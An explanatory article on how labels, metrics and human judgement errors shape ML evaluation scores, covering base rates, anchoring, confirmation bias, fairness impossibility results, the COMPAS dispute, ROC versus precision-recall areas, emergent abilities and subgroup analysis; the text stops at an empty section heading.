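# Biased inference and evaluation in machine learning: how metrics, benchmarks and human labels reproduce errors of judgement

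## How an evaluation turns judgements into a score

In machine learning, people build a computer program, called a model, by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Because nobody wrote the rules, people usually find out what a model can do by trying it. An evaluation is a standard way of doing this. People collect test items, record an answer for each one (the label), run the model on the items, and apply a rule (the metric) that turns the model's outputs and the labels into a number. They then use the number to conclude, for example, that the model is ready for use or that it performs better than another model.

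An evaluation score partly measures the model, but it also reflects the judgement of the people who chose the items, wrote the labels and picked the metric. Human judgement goes wrong in ways that psychologists have studied for more than sixty years. An error at any of these steps affects the score and is hard to distinguish from a property of the model.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a newspaper wants a classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) to flag toxic comments on its website for a moderator to review. The staff decide to test it first.

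Someone picks the comments, say 1,000 from last month, and in doing so judges what kinds of comments the classifier will be used on. Last month may not have included an election, and if the sample is drawn from comments that readers reported, it will contain far more abuse than the site does. Annotators, the people who assign labels, then read each comment and mark it toxic or harmless. They have to decide how to label sarcasm, a swear word between friends, and an insult that the commenter quotes in order to object to it. Their decisions become the ground truth, the labels that the evaluation treats as correct even if they are wrong.

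Whoever chooses the metric decides how bad a missed insult is compared with a wrongly flagged joke. Averaging over all 1,000 comments gives each one equal weight, regardless of who wrote it or whom it targeted. An editor then sees the result, 93.5%, and concludes that the classifier works. That conclusion is about toxicity in next month's comments, but the staff have observed only the classifier's agreement with a few annotators about last month's.

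People tend to overlook the labels once they have a score. In *The Gold in Bias*, Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) point out that the usual metrics are based on the assumption that labels reliably represent the truth, and that this assumption often fails when the data do not cover the range of cases the system will handle.

### From counts to rates

Every comment in the test has a label and an output, which gives four possible cases. A toxic comment that the classifier flags is a true positive, and one that it lets through is a false negative. A harmless comment that it flags is a false positive, and one that it leaves alone is a true negative. The table that counts the four cases is the confusion matrix. Here it is for the newspaper, with invented figures:

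| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: toxic | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Label: harmless | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The basic quantities are all fractions of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right: (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%.
- The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that it flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
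- The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags: 45 / 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic: 80 / 125, or 64%.
- The base rate is the share of comments that are toxic in the first place: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

The base rate describes the comments and not the classifier, but nobody can read accuracy or precision without it. A program that flagged nothing at all would have an accuracy of 90% here. Precision is just as sensitive. Keep the classifier exactly as it is, and suppose that only one comment in a hundred is toxic. Out of 10,000 comments it will flag 80 of the 100 toxic ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, and its precision drops from 64% to about 14%. (Which of these numbers an evaluator should prefer is a separate problem, since they can favour different models.)

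People are bad at adjusting for base rates in their heads. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each person was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects heard that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. One sketch contained nothing relevant to the question, so the right answer was the base rate, 70% or 30%, but both groups said 50%. Without a sketch, they used the base rate correctly. Similarly, an editor who knows that a classifier "catches 80% of abuse" may well forget to ask how much abuse there is.

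### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is an estimate's tendency to err in a consistent direction. In psychology, a cognitive bias is a consistent error of human judgement. In social and legal argument, bias means that a person, rule or system treats one group worse than another. The three often occur together, but each can occur alone. Writers on machine learning switch between these meanings.

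Statistical bias can occur alone if a fault in the newspaper's logging software loses the comments that arrive after midnight, which are the nastiest. Every estimate of the base rate is then too low, though nobody has misjudged anything and no group is worse off. Cognitive bias can occur alone if half of the annotators see a high number before they rate a comment and half see a low one. Each annotator's rating moves towards the number they saw, which is an error of judgement every time, but if the two effects are equally strong they cancel in the average. Social bias can occur without either of the other two. If the newspaper runs the classifier only on comments in English to save money, readers who write in Somali get no protection from abuse, even if the figures for the English comments are exact and the staff understand what they are doing.

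Maghool and Ceravolo argue that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference, so what counts as a distortion in one setting may be the intended behaviour in another. That seems right, and it is a reason to say which sense of "bias" is meant. The senses are easy to confuse. Maghool and Ceravolo's own classification, for example, lists confirmation bias as a form of social bias, although psychologists treat it as an error that anybody can make about any subject.

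### Random errors and consistent ones

Averaging more ratings reduces annotators' random errors but not the errors they share. Suppose annotators rate toxicity on a scale from 0 to 10, and each rating equals the true value plus a constant error *b* and a random error, up or down, of typical size *s*. If the random errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings differs from the true average by *b* plus a random amount of typical size *s*/√*n*. With *s* = 2, the random part is about 0.2 for 100 ratings and 0.02 for 10,000. If all the annotators are half a point too severe, the constant part is 0.5 in both cases. The larger sample is also slightly more misleading, because it makes the wrong average look precise.

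Intuition is a poor guide even to random error. Tversky and Kahneman told 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The smaller hospital will record many more, because the share of boys varies more in small samples. Only 21 students chose it, and 53 thought the two would be about the same. Someone who makes the same mistake about test sets will take a lucky result on 50 comments for a real difference between models.

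Accidental errors in yes-or-no labels need not cancel out. If annotators accidentally flip 5% of the labels in the newspaper's sample, about 45 harmless comments become "toxic" and about 5 toxic comments become "harmless", so the apparent base rate rises from 10% to 14%. The errors don't cancel because there are more harmless comments to mislabel. The classifier's measured accuracy falls from 93.5% to about 89%. A bigger test set would not restore it, because more data reduces only the chance variation in which labels are flipped. Still, accidental flips like these affect every classifier in the same way, so they shrink the gap in accuracy between two models by a tenth and leave the better one ahead.

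Consistent labelling errors can make the worse model score higher. Suppose annotators label 1,000 comments and mark every one that contains a swear word as toxic, including 40 friendly ones. Classifier A correctly passes those 40 and makes 50 mistakes on other comments, so its true accuracy is 95%. Classifier B makes the same 50 mistakes and also flags the 40 friendly comments, so its true accuracy is 91%. Measured against the faulty labels, A scores 91% and B scores 95%. Having the same annotators label ten times as many comments would give the same result with more confidence.

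So the errors to worry about are those that many people make in the same direction. Experiments have documented two of them, anchoring and confirmation bias, for decades.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards a value they have already seen, even an uninformative one. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked the subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

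They proposed that people start from the number at hand and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The starting point can also be a number people work out themselves. They gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product written in ascending order. Multiplying from the left reaches large numbers sooner in the first version than in the second. The median guesses were 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

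One form of anchoring replicates about as well as anything in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated tests of 13 effects in 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. They tested anchoring with four questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and found it in every sample on every question. The average estimates of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. But this test differed from the wheel experiment because, as the review *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* notes, the experimenters told participants that the true value lay above or below the anchor. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Chicago is right to use that information.

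The evidence for anchoring is much weaker when the numbers are plainly uninformative. The same review describes two experiments in which researchers rolled dice in front of participants to produce an anchor, then asked them at what price they would sell something. Neither found any effect. A famous earlier experiment found a large effect using the last digits of students' social security numbers, but those students were buying, and nobody has settled which difference between the experiments matters. Numbers that are merely present in the surroundings have little or no effect. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate the original finding, one of which found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original.

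The broadest survey, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stays large after a correction for unpublished null results. It also reports reduced or absent effects for random and incidental numbers. Contrary to what Tversky and Kahneman reported, it finds smaller effects where participants had an incentive to be accurate. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that incentives made little or no difference and that people who felt they knew more about the subject were less prone to anchoring. Its result on incentives is probably more reliable, since a survey can only compare studies that differ in many other ways.

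Anchoring is most dependable when people have to consider a number and have some reason to believe it. The wheel of fortune is a memorable example, but a less dependable one. An annotator who sees a machine's suggested label is in the more dependable situation, and so is a language model that sees an earlier grade while grading another model's answer. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that a low earlier grade lowered the scores of seven models out of eight.

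### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) describes the classic experiment on how people seek evidence. Wason told people that he was thinking of a rule for sets of three numbers, and that 2-4-6 obeyed it. They could propose other triples, and he would say whether each one fitted. When they felt sure of the rule, they said what they thought it was.

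Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two". They try 6-8-10 and 20-22-24, hear that both fit, and announce their guess. The guess is wrong because the rule is any three increasing numbers. Every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the broader rule, so a person who tries only such triples will always hear "yes". Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake. Of 29 subjects, six announced the right rule first time, 13 made one wrong announcement, nine made two or more, and one never reached a conclusion.

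The failure is real, but its interpretation is disputed. Klayman and Ha objected in 1987 that people who test cases that should fit their guess are not necessarily protecting a belief, since this is often a sensible way to test. The same habit would soon have produced a "no" if the guess had been too broad, but Wason chose a rule broader than the guess, so every such test produced a "yes". Instruction can also change the habit. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) had people list the properties of the first triple and test the opposite of each one, which nearly doubled the success rate.

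In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) chose 48 students with firm views on capital punishment, half for and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading both studies, the two groups reported that their views had moved further apart.

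Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got similar ratings, 3.2 points in favour among supporters and 2.8 against among opponents. People grade a study partly by whether they like its result, which is a clear risk whenever the people assessing a model already have an opinion of it.

The second finding, that mixed evidence drives people's views further apart, has held up less well. It depends on asking people how much they think their views have changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in such reports, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization happens, but seldom. The original design also had no control group, since every student read both studies. When Guess and Coppock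 randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, which suggests that people can be persuaded by a study even if they call it shoddy.

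## The choice of metric

An evaluator who avoids both anchoring and confirmation bias still has to choose a metric, and the same outputs can look fair or unfair, useful or useless, depending on the choice. The scores may all be correct, but they measure different things, and people often treat a measurement of one as conclusive about another.

### One set of predictions, several verdicts

Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag patients for a biopsy. The staff test it on 1,000 older patients, half of whom have the disease, and 1,000 younger patients, a tenth of whom have it. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones.

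| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 100 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Healthy and not flagged | 450 | 810 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 47.1% |
| Accuracy of a rule that flags nobody | 50% | 90% |

Judged by its true positive and false positive rates, the model treats the two groups alike. Its accuracy is higher for the younger patients, but its precision is much lower, and more than half of the younger patients it flags are healthy. A rule that never flags a younger patient is a percentage point more accurate than the model, even though it detects none of the disease in that group.

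The most useful metric depends on who needs it. An ill patient would want to know the true positive rate, which is the chance that the model catches the disease. A healthy patient would want to know the false positive rate, which is the chance of being sent for an unnecessary biopsy. A patient who has just been flagged, and the doctor who has to explain the result, need the precision, which is the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so it suits someone who thinks that missing a disease is no worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and few people in a hospital would think that.

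The two kinds of error also affect different people. The ill patients whom the model misses go home untreated, 100 in the older group and 20 in the younger. False alarms affect healthy patients and whoever pays for the biopsies. The false alarm rate is the same in both groups, but the younger group has more false alarms, 90 against 50, because more of its patients are healthy.

### Why the fairness criteria conflict

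It would be natural to ask for a model with the same precision and the same error rates in both groups. In general no such model exists, and a little algebra shows why. Write *p* for a group's base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate. The model correctly flags a share *pt* of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*)*f*, so

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

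Solving for the false positive rate gives

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × *t*.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates *p*, their false positive rates must differ, in proportion to *p* / (1 − *p*). That factor is 1 for the older patients and 1/9 for the younger ones. To raise precision among the younger patients to 88.9% without missing more disease, the hospital would have to cut their false positive rate to 1.1%, or 10 false alarms instead of 90. A healthy older patient would then be nine times as likely as a healthy younger one to have a needless biopsy, and could reasonably complain. The conflict does not arise if a model never flags a healthy person, but few models achieve this.

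Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group to whom the model gives a 30% risk, 30% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who are actually positive have the same average score in both groups.
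- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for the people who are actually negative.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate, *p*. If the ill have an average score of *y* and the healthy an average of *x*, then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*. Balance means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so if the base rates differ, this equation must hold for two different values of *p*. Since both sides are linear in *p*, it must then hold for every *p*, which requires *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The prediction is then perfect, because every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1.

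Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can all nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect, so settling for approximate fairness doesn't avoid the problem. Replacing the model with a person doesn't avoid it either, because the proof applies wherever the scores come from, including a judge's estimates.

### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial product that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had been arrested again within two years. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction that the defendant will reoffend. The published counts give these rates:

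| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and its critics all described the data correctly, but they used different metrics. ProPublica pointed to the false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the precision, which was about the same for both groups. Other critics added that the scores were well calibrated.

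ProPublica's argument is about who bears the score's errors. A high score can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, and the score's precision does not reduce the harm to that person. Chouldechova showed that if all high-risk defendants receive one sentence and all low-risk defendants a shorter one, then among people who do not reoffend, black defendants' average sentence exceeds white defendants' by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. Even after adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and charge, the odds of a false high score were 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

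Northpointe's case rests on the fact that a judge sees the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. As Kleinberg and colleagues observe, if the same score meant a different risk for black and white defendants, a judge would have a reason to treat them differently. But because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, equal precision makes some gap in error rates unavoidable. By the equation above, if precision and true positive rates had both been equal, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend.

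So the gap in false positive rates does not by itself prove a fault in the scores, and equal precision does not prove that using them is harmless. Closing the gap would have had a price too. Chouldechova estimated that, with precision held equal, matching the white false positive rate would have meant missing about 70% of black reoffenders. (Why the base rates differ is another question, and so is whether arrests are a good record of crime.)

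*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica mishandled screening dates, which inflated the share of reoffenders in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the precision but had little effect on the false positive and true positive rates, as expected when an error mostly changes the base rate. The error therefore weakens ProPublica's main finding less than it weakens Northpointe's reply, though correcting it does not show which of them chose the right criterion.

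### Measuring the disagreement

The algebra shows that fairness metrics can conflict, but not how often they do in practice. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure this with face recognition models, which had to decide whether two photographs from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the same person. Alsayed divided the people into four groups and compared the groups' accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates (a false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate). A disagreement index, where zero means perfect agreement, gave equal weight to how far apart the metrics were after rescaling and how differently they ranked the groups. The index fell only from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold for declaring a match rose from 0.20 to 0.28. With a second model, it ran from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed concluded that the metrics substantially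 disagree whichever model one uses.

These numbers can't support that conclusion. Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, not by demographic traits. The sample results by group are also impossible. One group has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3%, so its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, but the paper gives 90%. In the same results, one group does best on all three metrics and another does worst on all three. The index may still be high because its formula doesn't account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. If the groups are ranked by raw values, the index for the sample results is about 0.9.

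*Fair Enough* (2021) compares 26 fairness metrics for classifiers on seven datasets and finds that they fall into seven clusters. Metrics in the same cluster give the same majority verdict on every dataset. Disagreements are therefore mostly between clusters, and an evaluator who reports ten metrics from one cluster has measured roughly one kind of fairness.

### Thresholds and curves

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, so every rate discussed so far depends on both the model and the threshold. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the ratio of black to white false positive rates rose from about two to about three.

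Evaluators who don't want to commit to one threshold often use a curve that covers all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Guessing gives an area under this curve equal to the base rate, so areas are hard to compare between groups whose base rates differ.

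The area under an ROC curve can hide what people are arguing about. ProPublica computed a closely related measure, which was almost the same for white defendants (62.5%) and black defendants (62.3%).

The two areas also differ in how much they rise when a ranking improves. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that the ROC area is one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each ill patient's score in turn. The precision-recall area is the average precision at the same thresholds. If six patients, ranked from highest score to lowest, are healthy, ill, ill, healthy, ill and healthy, the ROC area is 0.56 and the precision-recall area is 0.59. Two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order, the first and second patients and the fourth and fifth. Swapping either pair raises the ROC area to 0.67. Swapping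 the top pair raises the precision-recall area to 0.76, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.64.

This matters for fairness because a group with a high base rate tends to fill the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues proved that if scores are perfectly calibrated for one group, and that group's base rate is close enough to zero, the correction that most improves the area under the precision-recall curve is almost certain to be in the other group. Choosing between models by this metric may therefore favor the one that improved most for the group with the higher base rate.

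One experiment compared two metrics on artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%. The researchers repeatedly made 15 slight shuffles of the scores and kept the one that did best on the chosen metric. Selecting by the area under the ROC curve improved the ranking in both groups. Selecting by the area under the precision-recall curve improved it in the 5% group but made it worse in the 1% group.

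On real data the effect was much weaker. Across four standard datasets, each split by sex and by race, the results were mixed where base rates were similar and showed a mild bias towards the group with the higher base rate where they differed more. The size of the bias closely followed the gap in base rates (a rank correlation of 0.905), but the eight data points come from only four datasets, so the p-value of 0.002 probably overstates the evidence. The claim is mathematically sound and plausible for rare conditions, but a large effect can't be assumed without checking each group.

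Many evaluators seem to have chosen their metric because other people had. McDermott and colleagues dispute the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric whenever positive cases are rare. They found 424 papers that repeat the claim, of which 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only papers that never make it.

### Sudden jumps

The choice of metric also affects how progress looks from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On charts of such abilities, scores stay near zero across several model sizes, then climb steeply. If these jumps are real, they are worrying, because a dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly.

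*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of the sudden jumps in performance seen in larger models come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it has a chance *q* of getting each digit right, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is *q* to the tenth power.

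| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of digits right | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Chance of getting the whole number right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

The model improves by one digit at every step, but its score barely moves and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look even more abrupt, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each item will usually score zero on 100 items.

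On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both of which give either full credit or none. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by how many edits would correct them, the sudden jumps in performance became smooth curves. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models got whole answers right more often than chance. They said that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones were artefacts.

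Some jumps in performance remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on two multiple-choice tests over the course of training. Performance starts to improve only once the model's loss, its general prediction error, falls below a certain level. The same turning point appears with accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

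In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they also depend on how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer rose reliably with computing power for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer's probability with those of the wrong options, they found a reliable rise for only 40%. Switching to a smooth metric such as the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability.

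Chance may also explain sudden jumps in ability as models grow. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. In one, models could handle longer sums than they had trained on. In the other, they mostly failed. Larger models were more often in the successful cluster, so the average rose fairly smoothly, but a chart with one model per size could show a sudden jump. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of exact answers.

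In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model for the cause of sudden improvements. They tested ten training runs at each of five model sizes on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next word stayed very low, then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next, at a different time in each run. The jump coincided with a change in which earlier words the model drew on. When they copied the new pattern into the version saved just before the jump, it recovered most of the improvement. The choice of metric cannot explain that result, although the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters.

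The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, which seems right. A steep curve under all-or-nothing scoring is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. To check for one, an evaluator has to rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric and, if the budget allows, train more than one model of each size.

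### Choosing by the cost of each error

The best basis for choosing a metric is the decision that the score will inform. An evaluator can make this choice before seeing any results, using an estimate of how bad each type of error is compared with the other. Choosing afterwards lets people pick whichever metric favours the model they like.

In the hospital example, if missing a disease is as bad as *k* unnecessary biopsies, the total harm of a policy is *k* times the number of sick patients who are missed, plus the number of healthy patients who have a biopsy.

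| Policy | Cost if *k* = 1 | Cost if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients: biopsy nobody | 100 | 1,000 |
| Younger patients: follow the model | 110 | 290 |
| Younger patients: biopsy everybody | 900 | 900 |
| Older patients: biopsy nobody | 500 | 5,000 |
| Older patients: follow the model | 150 | 1,050 |
| Older patients: biopsy everybody | 500 | 500 |

Accuracy is equivalent to setting *k* to 1, which is why the rule that flags no younger patients scored higher on it. At *k* = 10, the model is easily the best policy for younger patients, but for older patients the hospital would do better to ignore the model and biopsy them all. Neither accuracy nor precision would have shown this difference, and nor would the true positive and false positive rates, which are the same in both groups.

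The relative harm of missed cases and false alarms also determines the threshold. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the least harmful policy is to flag everyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + *k*), which is about 9% when *k* is 10. If nobody yet knows how people will use a model, McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area, because it gives every part of the ranking equal weight. They reserve the precision-recall area for cases where false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not at issue, such as choosing which molecules to send for laboratory tests. Whether all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate also depends on the use. It is the right choice for a model that fills in bank account numbers, where nine correct digits out of ten are worthless, but a poor one for forecasting what the next model will be able to do.

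People often disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, especially when the errors affect different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone else. Those figures would put the threshold for flagging a defendant at a 28% risk of reoffending or at about 6%. An evaluator can compare the models at both ends of the range. If the same model does less harm overall at both ends, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If not, the choice depends on how much harm to defendants is acceptable to prevent harm to victims, which can't be determined from test data.

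## Averages, subgroups and what a gap between them shows

Even a metric that weighs each kind of error sensibly is an average over the whole test set, so it can hide a failure that affects only some people. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of the test set, and the model's accuracy is *b* for that subgroup and *a* for everyone else, the overall accuracy is *a* − *w*(*a* − *b*). Suppose a model answering yes-or-no questions is only 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, for a subgroup that makes up 5% of the test set, and 95% accurate for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 92.75%, about two points lower than without the subgroup. An evaluator who looked only at the average would prefer this model to one that is 92% accurate for everybody.

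The obvious remedy is to report the metric separately for each subgroup, which is called disaggregated evaluation. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The test photographs showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the products were 88% to 94% accurate, but they misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

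The overall error rate depended heavily on who was in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, an existing face benchmark. IBM's product misclassified 12.1% of the parliamentarians. If the test set had had IJB-A's mix of people and the error rate within each group had stayed the same, it would have misclassified about 5%. The European photographs were generally sharper, which could also have explained the gap between groups. But South Africa's photographs were comparable to the European ones, and on the South African photographs alone Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

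Those error rates are old, and evaluators of face software now routinely break down errors by group. *FRTE Demographics*, from the US standards institute NIST, tabulates face recognition errors by age, sex and race. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest programs that estimate age from a face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States tied to mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

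### Searching for bad subgroups

Buolamwini and Gebru decided in advance which groups to compare, whereas Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups that nobody had named. Salaudeen and colleagues were questioning the common assumption that the models that do best on familiar data will also do best in a new setting.

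For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections of images to detect whether anything was abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. On average the assumption held, with a correlation of 0.85 across models between accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the new data. They then used OODSelect to look for images on which the assumption failed. The method starts from a table of which models got which images right. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights step by step to make the correlation as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the selection at a chosen size. The researchers ran the search on 60% of the models, chose its settings with another 20%, and measured the result on the rest.

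The researchers found a selection of 55,000 images, 77% of the new collection, on which models that did better on the familiar data tended to do worse. The paper gives the correlation as −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' department, says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This finding is about how the models rank, and a model can rank last on a set of images and still get most of them right, so it doesn't show that those models failed three quarters of the patients.

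It is also easy to find a large subset of a test on which the better of two models loses. Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items. Both are right on 780, only A is right on 120, only B is right on 70, and both are wrong on 30, so A wins by 90% to 85%. If we discard the 120 items that only A got right, B wins by 97% to 89% on the remaining 88% of the test, but this shows only that the models make different mistakes.

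The X-ray result is stronger evidence than this, because the reversal also appeared in models that the search had not used. It persisted, at a different strength, when the researchers searched with one family of model designs and tested with another. The correlation stayed at 0.84 when they selected 55,000 images at random, and also when they selected the 55,000 that models most often got wrong. Something about the images the search chose does seem to make models that do well on the familiar data do worse than others.

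Still, the 77% overstates the problem. Images that every model gets right hardly affect the correlation, so the search can include many of them. Similarly, both models got 780 of the 880 items above right. The share of patients on whom better models do worse may be much smaller.

The cause is uncertain too. Salaudeen and colleagues blame spurious correlations, features that predict the answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a marking that one hospital puts on its X-rays. But they tested the held-out models on the same images that the search had picked. If some of those images have wrong labels, a better model will be marked wrong on them more often, and the search will tend to pick them. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar and new data negatively correlated.

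A subgroup found by searching is therefore best treated as a lead to check. Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. Others can check this on new patients without searching again. On a collection of sketches, by contrast, the largest selection that reversed the ranking contained only 250 of 3,929 drawings, and the researchers warn that a selection this small may not be informative.

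### Why the best possible model has gaps

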